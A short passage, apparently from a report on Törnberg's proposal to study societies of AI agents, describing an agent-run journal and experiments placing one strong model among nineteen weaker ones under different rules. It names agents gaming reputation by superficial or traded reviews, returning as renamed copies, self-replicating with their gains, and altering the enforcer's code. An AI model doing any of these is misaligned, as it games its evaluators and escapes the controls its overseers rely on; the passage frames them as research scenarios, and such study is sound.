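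Responsibility rests with the agents' operators, because an agent that loses its reputation could return as a copy under another name. Törnberg still expects agents to look for weaknesses, for instance by writing superficial reviews or trading favourable ones. He designed and runs the journal, which he presents as an illustration, and he reports no results.

He proposes giving groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, then measuring what each group achieves and whether it stays within its limits. Researchers cannot do this with human societies, which never differ in only one rule. To study a capable minority, they would also need groups whose members differ in ability. They could place one strong model among nineteen weaker ones under two sets of rules, and compare how far its share of the wealth or votes rises above an equal share of 5 per cent. They could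 then let the strong model use its gains to make copies of itself, or give it a way to change the enforcer's code.
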